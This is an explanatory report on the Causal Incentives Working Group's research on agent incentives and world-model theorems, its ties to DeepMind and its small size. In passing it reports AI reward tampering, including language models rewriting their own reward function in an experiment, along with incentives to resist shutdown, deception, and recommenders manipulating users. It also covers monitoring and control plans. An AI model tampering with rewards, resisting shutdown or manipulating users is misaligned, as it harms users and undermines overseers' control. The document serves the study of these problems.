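Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models, and the error shrank with goal depth at about the predicted rate. In practice, an agent may therefore only need to be competent on average for the procedure to work.

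However, these agents had learned an explicit model and used it to plan. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model the agent already has, but doesn't test whether an agent without a built-in model acquires one. The remaining error probably came mostly from the agents themselves. With 10,000 steps, an agent sees each combination of state and action about 100 times, which would leave an error of about 0.03 in its own estimates.

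If an agent is competent by the standard of its own model, the procedure returns that model, including its mistakes. An overseer could therefore also use the procedure to look for the agent's false beliefs.

### Why many goals need less causal knowledge

An agent that pursues many goals in one environment needs to know the effects of its actions, but not how variables influence each other at the same moment. The umbrella owner, for example, can plan just as well with a model in which the forecast causes the rain, as long as nobody tampers with the radio forecast.

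Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent that can pursue new goals in a familiar environment still has some causal knowledge, since it knows the effects of its own actions, but Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much.

### What an observer can't predict

Recovering a causal model in this way requires observing the agent under every possible shift. Usually, people can observe a system in only one setting and want to know what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much they can infer.

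They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have observed it. They call such an agent grounded. It is weakly predictable in a new setting if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Doctors then want to use the AI for people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular value. In training, 40% of patients had this value naturally. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if they had it too.

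| Treatment | Patients with this blood pressure whom it helped, as a share of all patients | Possible success rate if everyone had this blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% to 80% |
| B | 40% | 40% to 100% |

An AI that believes the remaining patients would all do well on A and badly on B will choose A, because it expects a success rate of 80% on A and 40% on B. An AI with the opposite belief will choose B. Both beliefs fit the training data perfectly, so the observer can't predict the choice.

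In this simple case, an observer can rule out a decision exactly when its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. Suppose 80% of patients had the relevant blood pressure naturally, and B helped all of them while A helped a quarter. B would work for at least 80% of patients and A for at most 40%, so a grounded AI would never choose A. Prediction is therefore easier when the new conditions were already common in training.

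Bellot and colleagues also relaxed their assumptions. The table shows the lowest advantage in success rate that the AI might expect from one treatment over the other. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's lowest advantage over it is above zero.

| Assumption | Lowest advantage of B | Lowest advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its model is slightly wrong (total variation distance of up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
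| It pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of good results as good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It knows that blood pressure will change, but not how | −1 | −1 |

The last row holds for any system and any amount of data from the original setting. If the AI knows only that something will change, the observer can't rule out any decision. Data from several settings narrow the range of possible decisions, as do reliable assumptions about the causal graph.

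Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues ask whether the AI believes that a decision would have had a different utility if the person had belonged to another group. If the average observed utility is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI may believe the difference is anything from −0.6 to 0.4. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1. Observers can therefore never prove from behaviour that an AI believes its decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is close to fair.

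Behaviour does limit what the AI can believe about harm. By the definition of harm, B harms between 0% and 40% of patients compared with A, and A harms between 20% and 60% compared with B. The paper's general formula gives different limits and seems to contain an error, because it gives a harm of 1 for two decisions that always succeed, although neither can harm anyone compared with the other.

### How far the theorems reach

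Carey notes that real systems aren't fully general. The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent makes good decisions under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe. Current systems can be very useful without coming close to this. Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately, although a 2022 study found that such programs aren't learning the physics of folding. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since nobody has shown that AlphaFold would cope with arbitrary changes to that physics. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer shifts to have a less complete causal model, but they didn't prove how much it must know.

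The 2025 theorem assumes the agent is competent at goals that few people would set, such as making a hundred attempts with at most 24 failures. An agent that bets well on how often something happens must know roughly how often it happens, so the result is less surprising for these goals than the paper's title suggests. The theorem's strengths are its precise bound and the small number of goals it needs. A similar bound for ordinary tasks would be more informative about current systems.

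Carey also cautions that overseers may not be able to read the knowledge that a policy holds. The tester had to run three experiments to work out the forecaster's accuracy from the umbrella owner's choices. The work grows quickly with the size of the environment. With 20 hidden variables of two values each, the general method could need about ten million such switching points. The tester must also know the utility function and which variables exist, and for most deployed systems nobody fully knows either.

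Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Showing that the agent uses it requires looking inside the system. Richens and Everitt describe a study in which researchers trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The language model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, its predictions changed to match. This method requires access to the system's internals, while the extraction procedure requires only the agent's choices. The extraction procedure can also miss knowledge in an agent that understands its environment but plans badly.

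Richens and colleagues also write that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, which overstates the theorem. In their sense, an agent has a world model if its policy contains the necessary information. A system could meet this condition without a separate component for predicting the world, so Brooks could accept the theorem and still be right that engineers needn't build one. The disagreement arises partly because "world model" is a vague term. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes that it remains loosely defined and covers everything from learned simulators to models that generate observations and actions together. Zhu also argues that a single system can learn both to predict and to act.

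The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. These assumptions exclude most real agents, including language models, which can't observe the thoughts of the people they talk to. Richens and colleagues said it was unclear what an agent that sees only part of its environment would have to know about the hidden variables. In early 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extended the claim to partially observed and random settings, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* looked for similar theorems about decisions under uncertainty.

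## How did ties to a lab shape the problems chosen and the places of publication?

DeepMind employed the man who co-wrote nearly all of the group's papers. DeepMind staff and the researchers elsewhere focused on different subjects, but there is little sign that the lab affected where the group published. Members have publicly explained what the research is for but said little about how they chose their problems, so most claims about their motives are inferences.

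### Where the papers appeared

Of the 20 papers that the Causal Incentives Working Group lists on its website, 16 appeared in journals or at conferences. The other four were a 2019 workshop paper, a 2023 preprint on decision theory and two early papers that *Agent Incentives* replaced. The table sorts all 20 by the first author's employer. It lists Sebastian Farquhar, who led the paper on path-specific objectives, under DeepMind because he helped write the lab's announcement of *Discovering Agents* in the same year.

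| Venue | Subject | First author at DeepMind | First author elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | AI in general | 2 | 3 |
| NeurIPS and ICLR | Machine learning | 2 | 1 |
| *Artificial Intelligence* (journal) | AI in general | 1 | 1 |
| AAMAS | Systems with several agents | 0 | 2 |
| UAI | Reasoning under uncertainty | 0 | 1 |
| TARK | Knowledge and rationality | 0 | 1 |
| *Synthese* (journal) | Philosophy | 1 | 0 |
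| SciPy | Scientific computing | 0 | 1 |
| Workshop or preprint only | | 2 | 2 |

First authorship is a crude measure because the list marks several authors as equal contributors, such as Everitt, Carey and Langlois on *Agent Incentives*.

All five AAAI papers date from 2021 and 2022. The seven listed conference and journal papers from 2023 and 2024 appeared in six different venues. The list is missing at least two later papers, which bring the total to at least 18. One, on measuring goal-directedness, appeared at NeurIPS in December 2024, and the other, the long version of *Agent Incentives*, appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025.

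First authors' career needs and the existing venues for their subjects explain most of this pattern more simply than the lab's preferences do. Ten of the 16 papers had a first author outside DeepMind, usually a doctoral student or a research fellow, and people at that stage need peer-reviewed publications. Researchers on graphical models and causality already met at UAI, and game theorists who work on AI already published at AAMAS and TARK. DeepMind's own staff chose equally academic venues, including a philosophy journal for the work on reward tampering.

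Labs sometimes keep safety research private. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) mention commercial advantage and national security among the reasons. Neither applies strongly to theorems about causal diagrams, so DeepMind had little reason to withhold the group's papers.

### Who wrote what

Sixteen of the 20 papers have authors from both DeepMind and other institutions. In 11 of those 16, the first author worked outside DeepMind. Usually, therefore, a student or fellow led the paper and worked on it with Everitt and sometimes his colleagues from the lab.

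DeepMind staff alone wrote only three of the papers: the first paper on incentives, the comparison of AGI safety frameworks and the 2024 theorem on causal world models. Two others come close. Three DeepMind researchers wrote the paper on reward tampering with Marcus Hutter, Everitt's former supervisor, and Richens wrote *Counterfactual Harm* with two people outside the group. One paper, the study of games with forgetful players, has no DeepMind author. It won the best paper award at TARK in 2023.

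Subjects also differed by affiliation. Oxford researchers led all three papers on games with several agents, and Abate and Wooldridge co-authored each one. Two later papers, on interventions in causal games (2024) and on collective agency (2026), also concern several agents and have no DeepMind author. DeepMind had its own game theory team, as Delaney and colleagues note, but the group's work on games grew out of the Oxford students' doctorates.

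The papers written mostly or wholly at DeepMind are about single agents. They cover whether an agent will tamper with its reward, how to compare designs for AGI, and what a capable agent must know. This focus continued after the students finished. In 2025 Richens, Everitt and others at the lab proved the second world-model theorem and studied how far behaviour can predict an agent's choices. One would expect this split if people worked on what their supervisors or employers knew best, even if no one at the lab assigned topics.

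### Did the lab steer the choice of problems?

The best evidence of DeepMind's influence is that it paid for this work and advertised some of it as its own. In August 2022 the company announced *Discovering Agents* on its website. Kenton and colleagues opened the post with the aim of building "safe, aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems" and closed it by calling the presence of an agent in a system a key concern for assessing risks from AGI. The post lists MacDermott, a student at Imperial, among the authors but does not mention Imperial or the working group.

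Tampering, resistance to shutdown and deception concerned DeepMind, a lab that expected to build AGI. They also concerned the Future of Humanity Institute, which employed Carey, and the wider community of safety researchers that the group's reading list drew on. Carey had published on whether AI systems would accept correction before he worked with anyone at DeepMind on causal diagrams. Interest in these problems brought the two sides together, so it can't have come only from the lab.

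The recommender and hiring examples are harder to interpret. Google owns both DeepMind and YouTube, so the group may have chosen recommenders because they mattered to the company. But researchers outside the group had designed both the simulated platform in the main recommender experiment and the definition of fairness that the group built on. Carolyn Ashurst, who was not at DeepMind, led the paper with the hiring example. The recommender examples are also unflattering to the company, since the algorithm in them radicalises users to get clicks.

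A more likely reason is that such examples made the work understandable to reviewers who didn't care about AGI. Only one of the 20 titles, that of the workshop paper, mentions AGI. The members' 2023 UAI tutorial refers to safe AI in its title, while the related blog series for safety researchers refers to safe AGI. The members seem to have adapted their wording to the audience.

The students would probably have turned to language models without any encouragement from DeepMind, since most of the field did so in the same period. The group's experiments used small grids and simulated users until 2022 and included language models from 2023, by which time such models also dominated the lab's research. But the studies of intention and character traits that Ward led used other companies' models, which counts against a direct link to the lab. The group first used Google's Gemini models in the 2025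 study of goal-directedness, which Everitt led.

Some topics had no evident use for a company. The 2023 preprint by MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli uses mechanised causal graphs to define different decision theories, which are competing accounts of what makes a choice rational. Philosophers have argued about these for decades. Everitt's work on the paper suggests he had considerable freedom in choosing topics.

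Most of the members outside DeepMind had public or charitable funding, so the lab had no grant or salary to withdraw from them. It could still have influenced them through Everitt's interests, since a student who wanted to work with him had to propose something he found worthwhile. An author list would not show this kind of influence.

### How a review of company research classified the work

Delaney and colleagues wanted to learn which kinds of safety research AI companies do, so that governments and philanthropists could fund the rest. They found 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into the category that fitted it best.

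They discuss *Discovering Agents* and the paper on path-specific objectives under "safety by design", in the part on agent foundations, which covers attempts to define concepts such as agency and optimisation rigorously. Safety by design contains two of the 80 papers, or 3%, and these are probably the two, since no other company papers are discussed there. Another 31 papers were about improving human feedback and 19 about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

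The figure understates the contribution of DeepMind staff because the reviewers included a paper only if a company's website presented it or its first author gave a company as an affiliation. Eight of the 12 papers on the group's list from 2022 to 2024 had first authors outside DeepMind. The review found no papers on multi-agent safety and only three on honest AI. The causal games paper, led by Hammond at Oxford, and the deception paper, led by Ward at Imperial, would have suited those categories but were probably outside the search. Delaney and colleagues concede that their rules also excluded relevant DeepMind work on multi-agent systems.

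Their label, safety by design, fits the group only in part. They use it to mean a search for alternatives to deep learning, the training of large neural networks that current AI depends on. The group's definitions are abstract, but it wanted to apply them to ordinary learning systems, and Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on neural networks.

In the review, Delaney and colleagues also consider how much each kind of research helps a company's reputation, its readiness for regulation and the usefulness of its products. Safety by design does badly on all three. The public pays little attention to speculative long-term work, regulators can't easily require it, and it seems unlikely to improve products as long as scaling up existing methods still works. They therefore expected such research to progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or universities.

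The group had that support from the start, through its students and fellows. But DeepMind also paid several researchers to do the same work for years, which is hard to explain by commercial incentives. The reviewers note that the values of staff and leaders may lead companies to do more safety research than their interests would suggest, but they left values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how these would affect the choice of topics. The most plausible explanation here is that the lab let a few safety researchers pursue an approach they believed in.

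### The group's place in Google DeepMind's safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out how Google DeepMind meant to prevent severe harm from AGI. Five of its 30 authors (Everitt, Farquhar, Kenton, Krakovna and Legg) had also written papers that appear on the group's list.

Shah and colleagues' plan has little in common with the group's method, and causal models are not among the plan's main areas of work. To deal with AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, they propose using AI to help people judge a model's answers, training the model on cases where it is likely to fail, and monitoring it as one would an untrusted employee. Neither the introduction nor the chapter on risks cites a paper from the group's list, although the introduction cites a 2018 survey of the field by Everitt and others. The chapter on risks illustrates tampering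 with an experiment in which language models occasionally rewrote their own reward function.

Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods, and they favour areas that already have empirical support. They mention agent foundations only as a bet worth making over a longer period. They also leave aside harms that arise among many people and AI systems when no single one is at fault, which is where the Oxford work on games would be most relevant.

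The group's original idea is most visible in their list of possible safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. One type is the argument from incentives that a system should pursue the intended goal because training rewards it. Shah and colleagues object that a system may learn a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards in training. The objection applies equally to an influence diagram, which shows what an agent would do if it pursued the stated utility.

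The chapter's definition of misalignment may reflect the group's thinking. Under this definition, an AI system is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developers didn't intend, and what it "knows" includes information in its training process. *Discovering Agents* had similarly treated a trained policy and its training as one agent. Kenton and Everitt worked on both papers, but the chapter doesn't mention the connection, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

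Arb Research's 2025 review counts the group among Google DeepMind's safety teams and names Everitt and Richens among the lab's researchers, but none of the 14 publications it lists for the lab is about causal incentives. The group's method remained a minor part of the lab's safety programme.

### A comment about lab safety teams

Critics of the labs have a different worry about such ties, that safety research ends up helping companies build more capable systems. In an online discussion of this question, a commenter claimed that most lab safety teams mainly reassure the public and make models more obedient, and an interpretability researcher disagreed. The commenter replied that they "unqualifiedly love the causal incentives group", and then set out doubts about published safety research.

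Those doubts are about interpretability, not the group's papers. The commenter feared that a better understanding of neural networks would give other researchers ideas for improving them faster than it would make powerful AI safe, but accepted that most of the interpretability researcher's papers could do some good.

Later in the discussion, the commenter argued that theories of alignment should apply to deep learning from the start, and cited the group's work as one of the few examples that partly did. Another participant was more pessimistic about theory in general, because nobody has an AGI to test it on.

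The group's proof that general agents must contain world models probably did little to encourage engineers to build them, since engineers were already doing so before it appeared. One could extend the worry about capabilities to such theorems, but the commenter didn't.

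## Why did the group stay small?

No member seems to have publicly explained why the group never grew. The evidence is staffing estimates, members' careers, and what members and other researchers have written about the method. It supports some explanations much better than others.

### How small it was

The group's website lists 20 papers, of which three first came out in 2019, one in 2020, four in 2021, five in 2022, five in 2023 and two in 2024. Members published at least three more in 2024, five in 2025 and one in 2026. One of the 2025 papers, which Ward wrote with two other researchers, is about what agents believe about one another's beliefs and appears in Arb Research's 2025 review. By this count, the group produced four or five papers a year from 2021 to 2025. The count depends on judgment about which later papers to include, because some, such as the studies of language models, hardly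 use causal diagrams.

Outside reviewers have also estimated how many people work on each approach to AI safety, in full-time equivalents (two people who each spend half their time on a topic count as one). The table compares causal incentives with three other research agendas. The learning-theoretic agenda, led by Vanessa Kosoy, tries to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Developmental interpretability, led by the organisation Timaeus, studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Capability evaluations test what trained models can do.

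| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal incentives | 4–8 | 1–10 | No estimate |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Developmental interpretability | 10 | 10 or more | 10–50 |
| Capability evaluations | About 63 | Over 100 | Over 100 |

These are rough guesses. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) is based on about an hour of work per entry and only public information. The 2025 figure for developmental interpretability also covers a broader category than the earlier ones. But the estimates for causal incentives fit what is known about the membership. Only seven of the 13 members in July 2023 had a paper on the group's list, and several of those were students with other projects.

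The group was much smaller than the teams that test models or study their internals, but about the usual size for theoretical work. In 2024, the reviewers estimated that most theoretical agendas had ten people or fewer. Part of the reason the group stayed small is that most groups of its kind do.

In 2025, Arb Research didn't list causal incentives among the theoretical agendas. It put the study of language models' goal-directedness under capability evaluations, and Hammond under work on systems of several AIs. The missing estimate may reflect a change in how the reviewers sorted the work, so it doesn't show that nobody was doing it.

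### No jobs to offer

The best-documented explanation is that the group couldn't employ anyone. Members who finished a doctorate had to find paid work elsewhere, with employers who had their own aims. Hammond, Fox and Ward all moved to other safety organisations.

Their topics changed with their jobs. Hammond's 2025 publications include a long report on the risks from many interacting AI systems and a paper on how a weak system can check the claims of stronger ones. Other members took up separate projects. In 2023, Damiano Fornasiere and a colleague received $60,300 from Manifund, a platform for funding small projects, to define formally what it means for people to lose power. In 2025, MacDermott wrote about the difference between using a detector of misaligned behaviour to check a model and using it to train one. People could work on these subjects, which are close to the group's, without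 belonging to it.

DeepMind could have hired some of the graduates, but there is no public record of whether it had jobs for them or whether they wanted to work there.

Timaeus also began with abstract mathematics, but as an organisation it could accept grants and hire people. It had raised $145,000 by 2023, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* puts its publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024 at about $700,000. For causal incentives, the same review lists EA Funds, Manifund and DeepMind as funders but gives no amount, only "some tacitly" from DeepMind. The comparison is imperfect because Timaeus applies its mathematics directly to neural networks, which may have appealed to funders. The causal incentives group also does not appear to have tried to raise money for paid positions.

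Relying on doctoral students also limited what the group could study. In a public discussion in 2021, a member conceded that the group had done little work on safety problems in the previous year, partly because each project had to fit into someone's doctorate. The member expected the same for the coming year. Students need results they can finish and defend as their own, which favours well-defined theorems over a long joint effort to apply the method.

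The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. This probably had little effect on the group's size, since Carey had already left and the Oxford students were finishing their doctorates. At most, it removed one place that might have employed them afterwards.

### What the method requires

In his thesis, Carey notes that only a handful of later works used incentive concepts in practical experiments. He suggests that "one potential reason" is the knowledge the method requires. For example, a recommender may learn to manipulate its users' preferences. To train it with a path-specific objective, the designer needs either a model of how those preferences would develop naturally or the system's own causal model of how its recommendations change them.

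Most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive. Carey adds that the redesigned system might not perform as well as the original. A company would therefore have to pay for the data without knowing how much performance it might lose. Farquhar and colleagues avoided these problems by using simulated users.

Carey says that a designer doesn't always need a complete causal model. He also describes two other limitations, though not as reasons for the lack of experiments. The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and its strength is difficult to measure because response, instrumental control and impact incentives are all defined by counterfactuals. An agent that predicts the effects of its actions perfectly well may still be unable to answer counterfactual questions. Carey suggests either making further assumptions about which factors are independent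 or replacing the definitions with ones that are easier to test.

The other limitation is that researchers often developed an incentive concept first and then looked for a use for it. Carey recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts only where they help. For example, if developers want an AI system to explain its decisions, response incentives could show which observations would affect an optimal agent's decisions. The developers would also have to measure how much each observation matters, and to establish whether the system can report its reasons at all, which has little to do with incentives.

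Carey's own thesis contains an example of work that started from the tool. One of its three main chapters gives a partial result on which observations can be valuable in insoluble diagrams. The proof does not work in some diagrams because other decisions can encode and pass on the missing information, making the observation unnecessary. Carey describes a complete solution as "at least mildly relevant to causal approaches to AI safety", a modest benefit for one of the hardest problems the group worked on.

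This is good evidence about the method because it comes from a founder of the group. But it explains why the method had few users better than why the group had few members. The two are probably connected, since a more widely used method would have attracted more students and funding.

### Was growth ever the aim?

Under the online summary of *Discovering Agents*, a reader recalled that working out the graph for an agent and its environment had been demanding a couple of years earlier, and expected this to make adoption harder. Everitt, however, thought clearer concepts were a far more important aim than practical algorithms, both for that paper and for the rest of the group's work on the diagrams.

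If the group's main aim was to clarify concepts, the number of experiments it ran is the wrong measure of its success. A few people can clarify a concept, and others can use the result without joining the group. This would also explain why the group never tried to become an organisation.

Other statements by the group fit this view less well. The summary Everitt was replying under offers "modelling advice for the practitioner" and says the results let people analyse an agent's incentives with greater confidence. The group also built PyCID for people who wanted to compute with the diagrams. It seems to have wanted both clearer concepts and practical use, and was more successful with the first. Everitt was answering a question about cost, so his reply may also have emphasised concepts more than he would have elsewhere.

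### Christiano's doubts

At a public question-and-answer session in 2021, someone asked Paul Christiano how valuable he found several theoretical approaches to AI safety. Christiano, whose actor-critic example had already exposed a weakness in the analysis of incentives, gave his opinion of the group's whole agenda, but warned that his thoughts were half-baked and that he didn't know some of the work well.

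He approved of analysing the incentives of reinforcement learning systems before deploying them, and of getting researchers in that field to think about the question formally. But he had three concerns:

1. Most systems that people want to deploy will have some worrying incentive to control things. A test that flags nearly all of them can't separate the safe from the unsafe.
2. Developers therefore need to know in detail how a particular system responds to its incentives. Once they know that, it is less clear why they would need a general framework.
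3. The existing analysis missed important incentives. Suppose one agent predicts the world, and a second chooses actions to make the first agent's predictions about them come out well. The pair has an incentive to manipulate the world, but the diagrams couldn't easily represent it.

Christiano was somewhat more excited about the learning-theoretic agenda than about causal incentives, and thought work on the foundations of agency probably fell between the two.

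A member of the group replied that he was right about the facts but that they left more room for hope. The member agreed that removing every control incentive was infeasible. The group aimed to take particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, and prove either how to remove the incentive or why that was impossible under realistic assumptions. Proving it impossible would also be useful, because it would justify spending more on approaches in which the system learns what people want. The member was also confident that the group would find a good account of incentives for several agents.

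The group did part of this. Carey and Everitt's 2023 paper on shutdown dealt with one such variable, although it didn't show how to remove an agent's incentive to influence the request to stop. Carey largely concedes the second concern in remarks on the strength of incentives. The group didn't address the third until its 2026 paper on collective agency, which dealt with it for a very simple system.

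However, Christiano's answer is weak evidence about why the group stayed small. He was one respected researcher giving a quick opinion, and nothing shows that a funder or student acted on it. The answer is useful because he identified problems with the method three years before Carey described similar ones.

### The pull of language models

Over the same years, most new safety work was about language models. In 2024, the reviewers estimated that more than 1,000 people were training models on feedback to improve their behaviour, a category that includes many ordinary employees of AI companies. More than 100 people were studying models' internals. Someone who wanted to work on AI safety could find a paid job in these areas, and could test ideas on real systems within days.

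This pull also affected theorists. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* says that shard theory, which began as a theory of how values form inside an agent, had by then become "more of an empirical ML agenda". Its entry on causal incentives says that the work was originally meant to help people design environments in which AI systems have no incentive to misbehave, "hence the name". It describes the current aim as understanding agents with causal models. Everitt's 2025 experiments were on language models and used no influence diagrams.

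Competition from empirical work probably made it harder to recruit, but the evidence is circumstantial. No member has said publicly that they gave up causal models for this reason, and a growing field can also bring new people to a small topic. The learning-theoretic agenda is even further from language models, yet its estimated size stayed at two or three people throughout. This explanation ranks behind the lack of jobs and the difficulty of applying the method.

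### Unfinished plans and outside users

The members' work as a group, such as explaining the research to newcomers and keeping a shared list, seems to have slowed after 2023. The blog series they began that year announced more topics than its five posts cover, and the group's website fell out of date. The members still published as many papers in 2025 as in 2023, but by then most of the new papers came from Google DeepMind, and the rest came from former students with new collaborators.

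Meanwhile, the group's ideas were spreading to people who had never been members. Carey lists several examples. Ashton and Franklin proposed in 2022 that instrumental control incentives could help describe manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2023. In 2024, Sharkey and colleagues suggested using incentive concepts in safety audits. Another team used the group's models in 2023 to study when a system's goal rewards unfairness. That team's first author, Jørgensen, is apparently the researcher who later led the paper on collective agency with Hammond.

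Most of these are proposals rather than tests. Carey called his thesis a partial success in getting the ideas applied to safe AI design, and wrote that it wasn't yet known how well attempts to turn them into practical specifications would work.
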